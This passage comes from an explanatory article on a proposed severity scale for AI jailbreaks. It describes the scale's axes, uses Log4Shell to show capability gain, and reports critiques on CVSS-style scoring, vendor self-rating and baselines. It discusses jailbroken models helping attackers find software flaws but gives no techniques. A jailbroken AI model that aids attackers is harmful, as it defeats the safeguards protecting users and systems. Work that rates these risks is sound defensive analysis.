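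Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The same finding today would bring no gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the jailbreak would rate only CJS-0.

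The scale's measure of capability gain partly reflects precision, because it is lower if an attacker has to sort good outputs from bad ones. If a jailbroken model reports 100 possible flaws and five are real, its precision is 5%, and someone with expertise still has to check the list. Breadth is similar to a miss rate, but it is measured across kinds of task instead of prompts, so it depends on which tasks the assessors think to try. The other two axes roughly measure effort, and one of them, discoverability, can rise from zero to the maximum score on the day somebody publishes the technique.

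### Objections to the scale

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first. The scores measure how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected computer matters. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US government has since dropped CVSS as the basis for its repair deadlines.

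A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the harm also depends on what the model can access. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an AI agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic's four axes don't account for this difference, so each organisation would have to adjust the score itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

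Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. Anthropic, for example, would have benefited from a low score in June. Resilient Cyber would prefer that the scale be run by an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's writer discloses being a founding member of that project. Its founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

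Other scoring systems would rank jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a technique that works on many companies' models. Anthropic's breadth axis counts only the tasks a technique unlocks, so a jailbreak that defeated ten companies' safeguards could get the same breadth score as one that defeated a single company's.

A shared scale might at least have made the government's decisions easier to compare. Forkast, a news site, pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely even though the institute's findings suggested its jailbreaks might be more severe than the one that led to Fable 5's suspension. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score at or near zero for capability gain. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would probably score high for breadth, because they worked across a whole domain, but low for discoverability while the institute kept them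 secret.

The choice of baseline may matter most. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with all widely available tools, including other AI models, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues compare it with conventional tools. Suppose ten companies each release a model that can write the same dangerous attack, which nobody could write without AI. On Anthropic's baseline, a jailbreak that unlocks only this attack on one of the models scores zero, because the other nine are available. Blocking the attack on a single model would indeed do little to stop attackers and would inconvenience defenders. But all ten jailbreaks would count as informational, even though the models together had given attackers a new ability.
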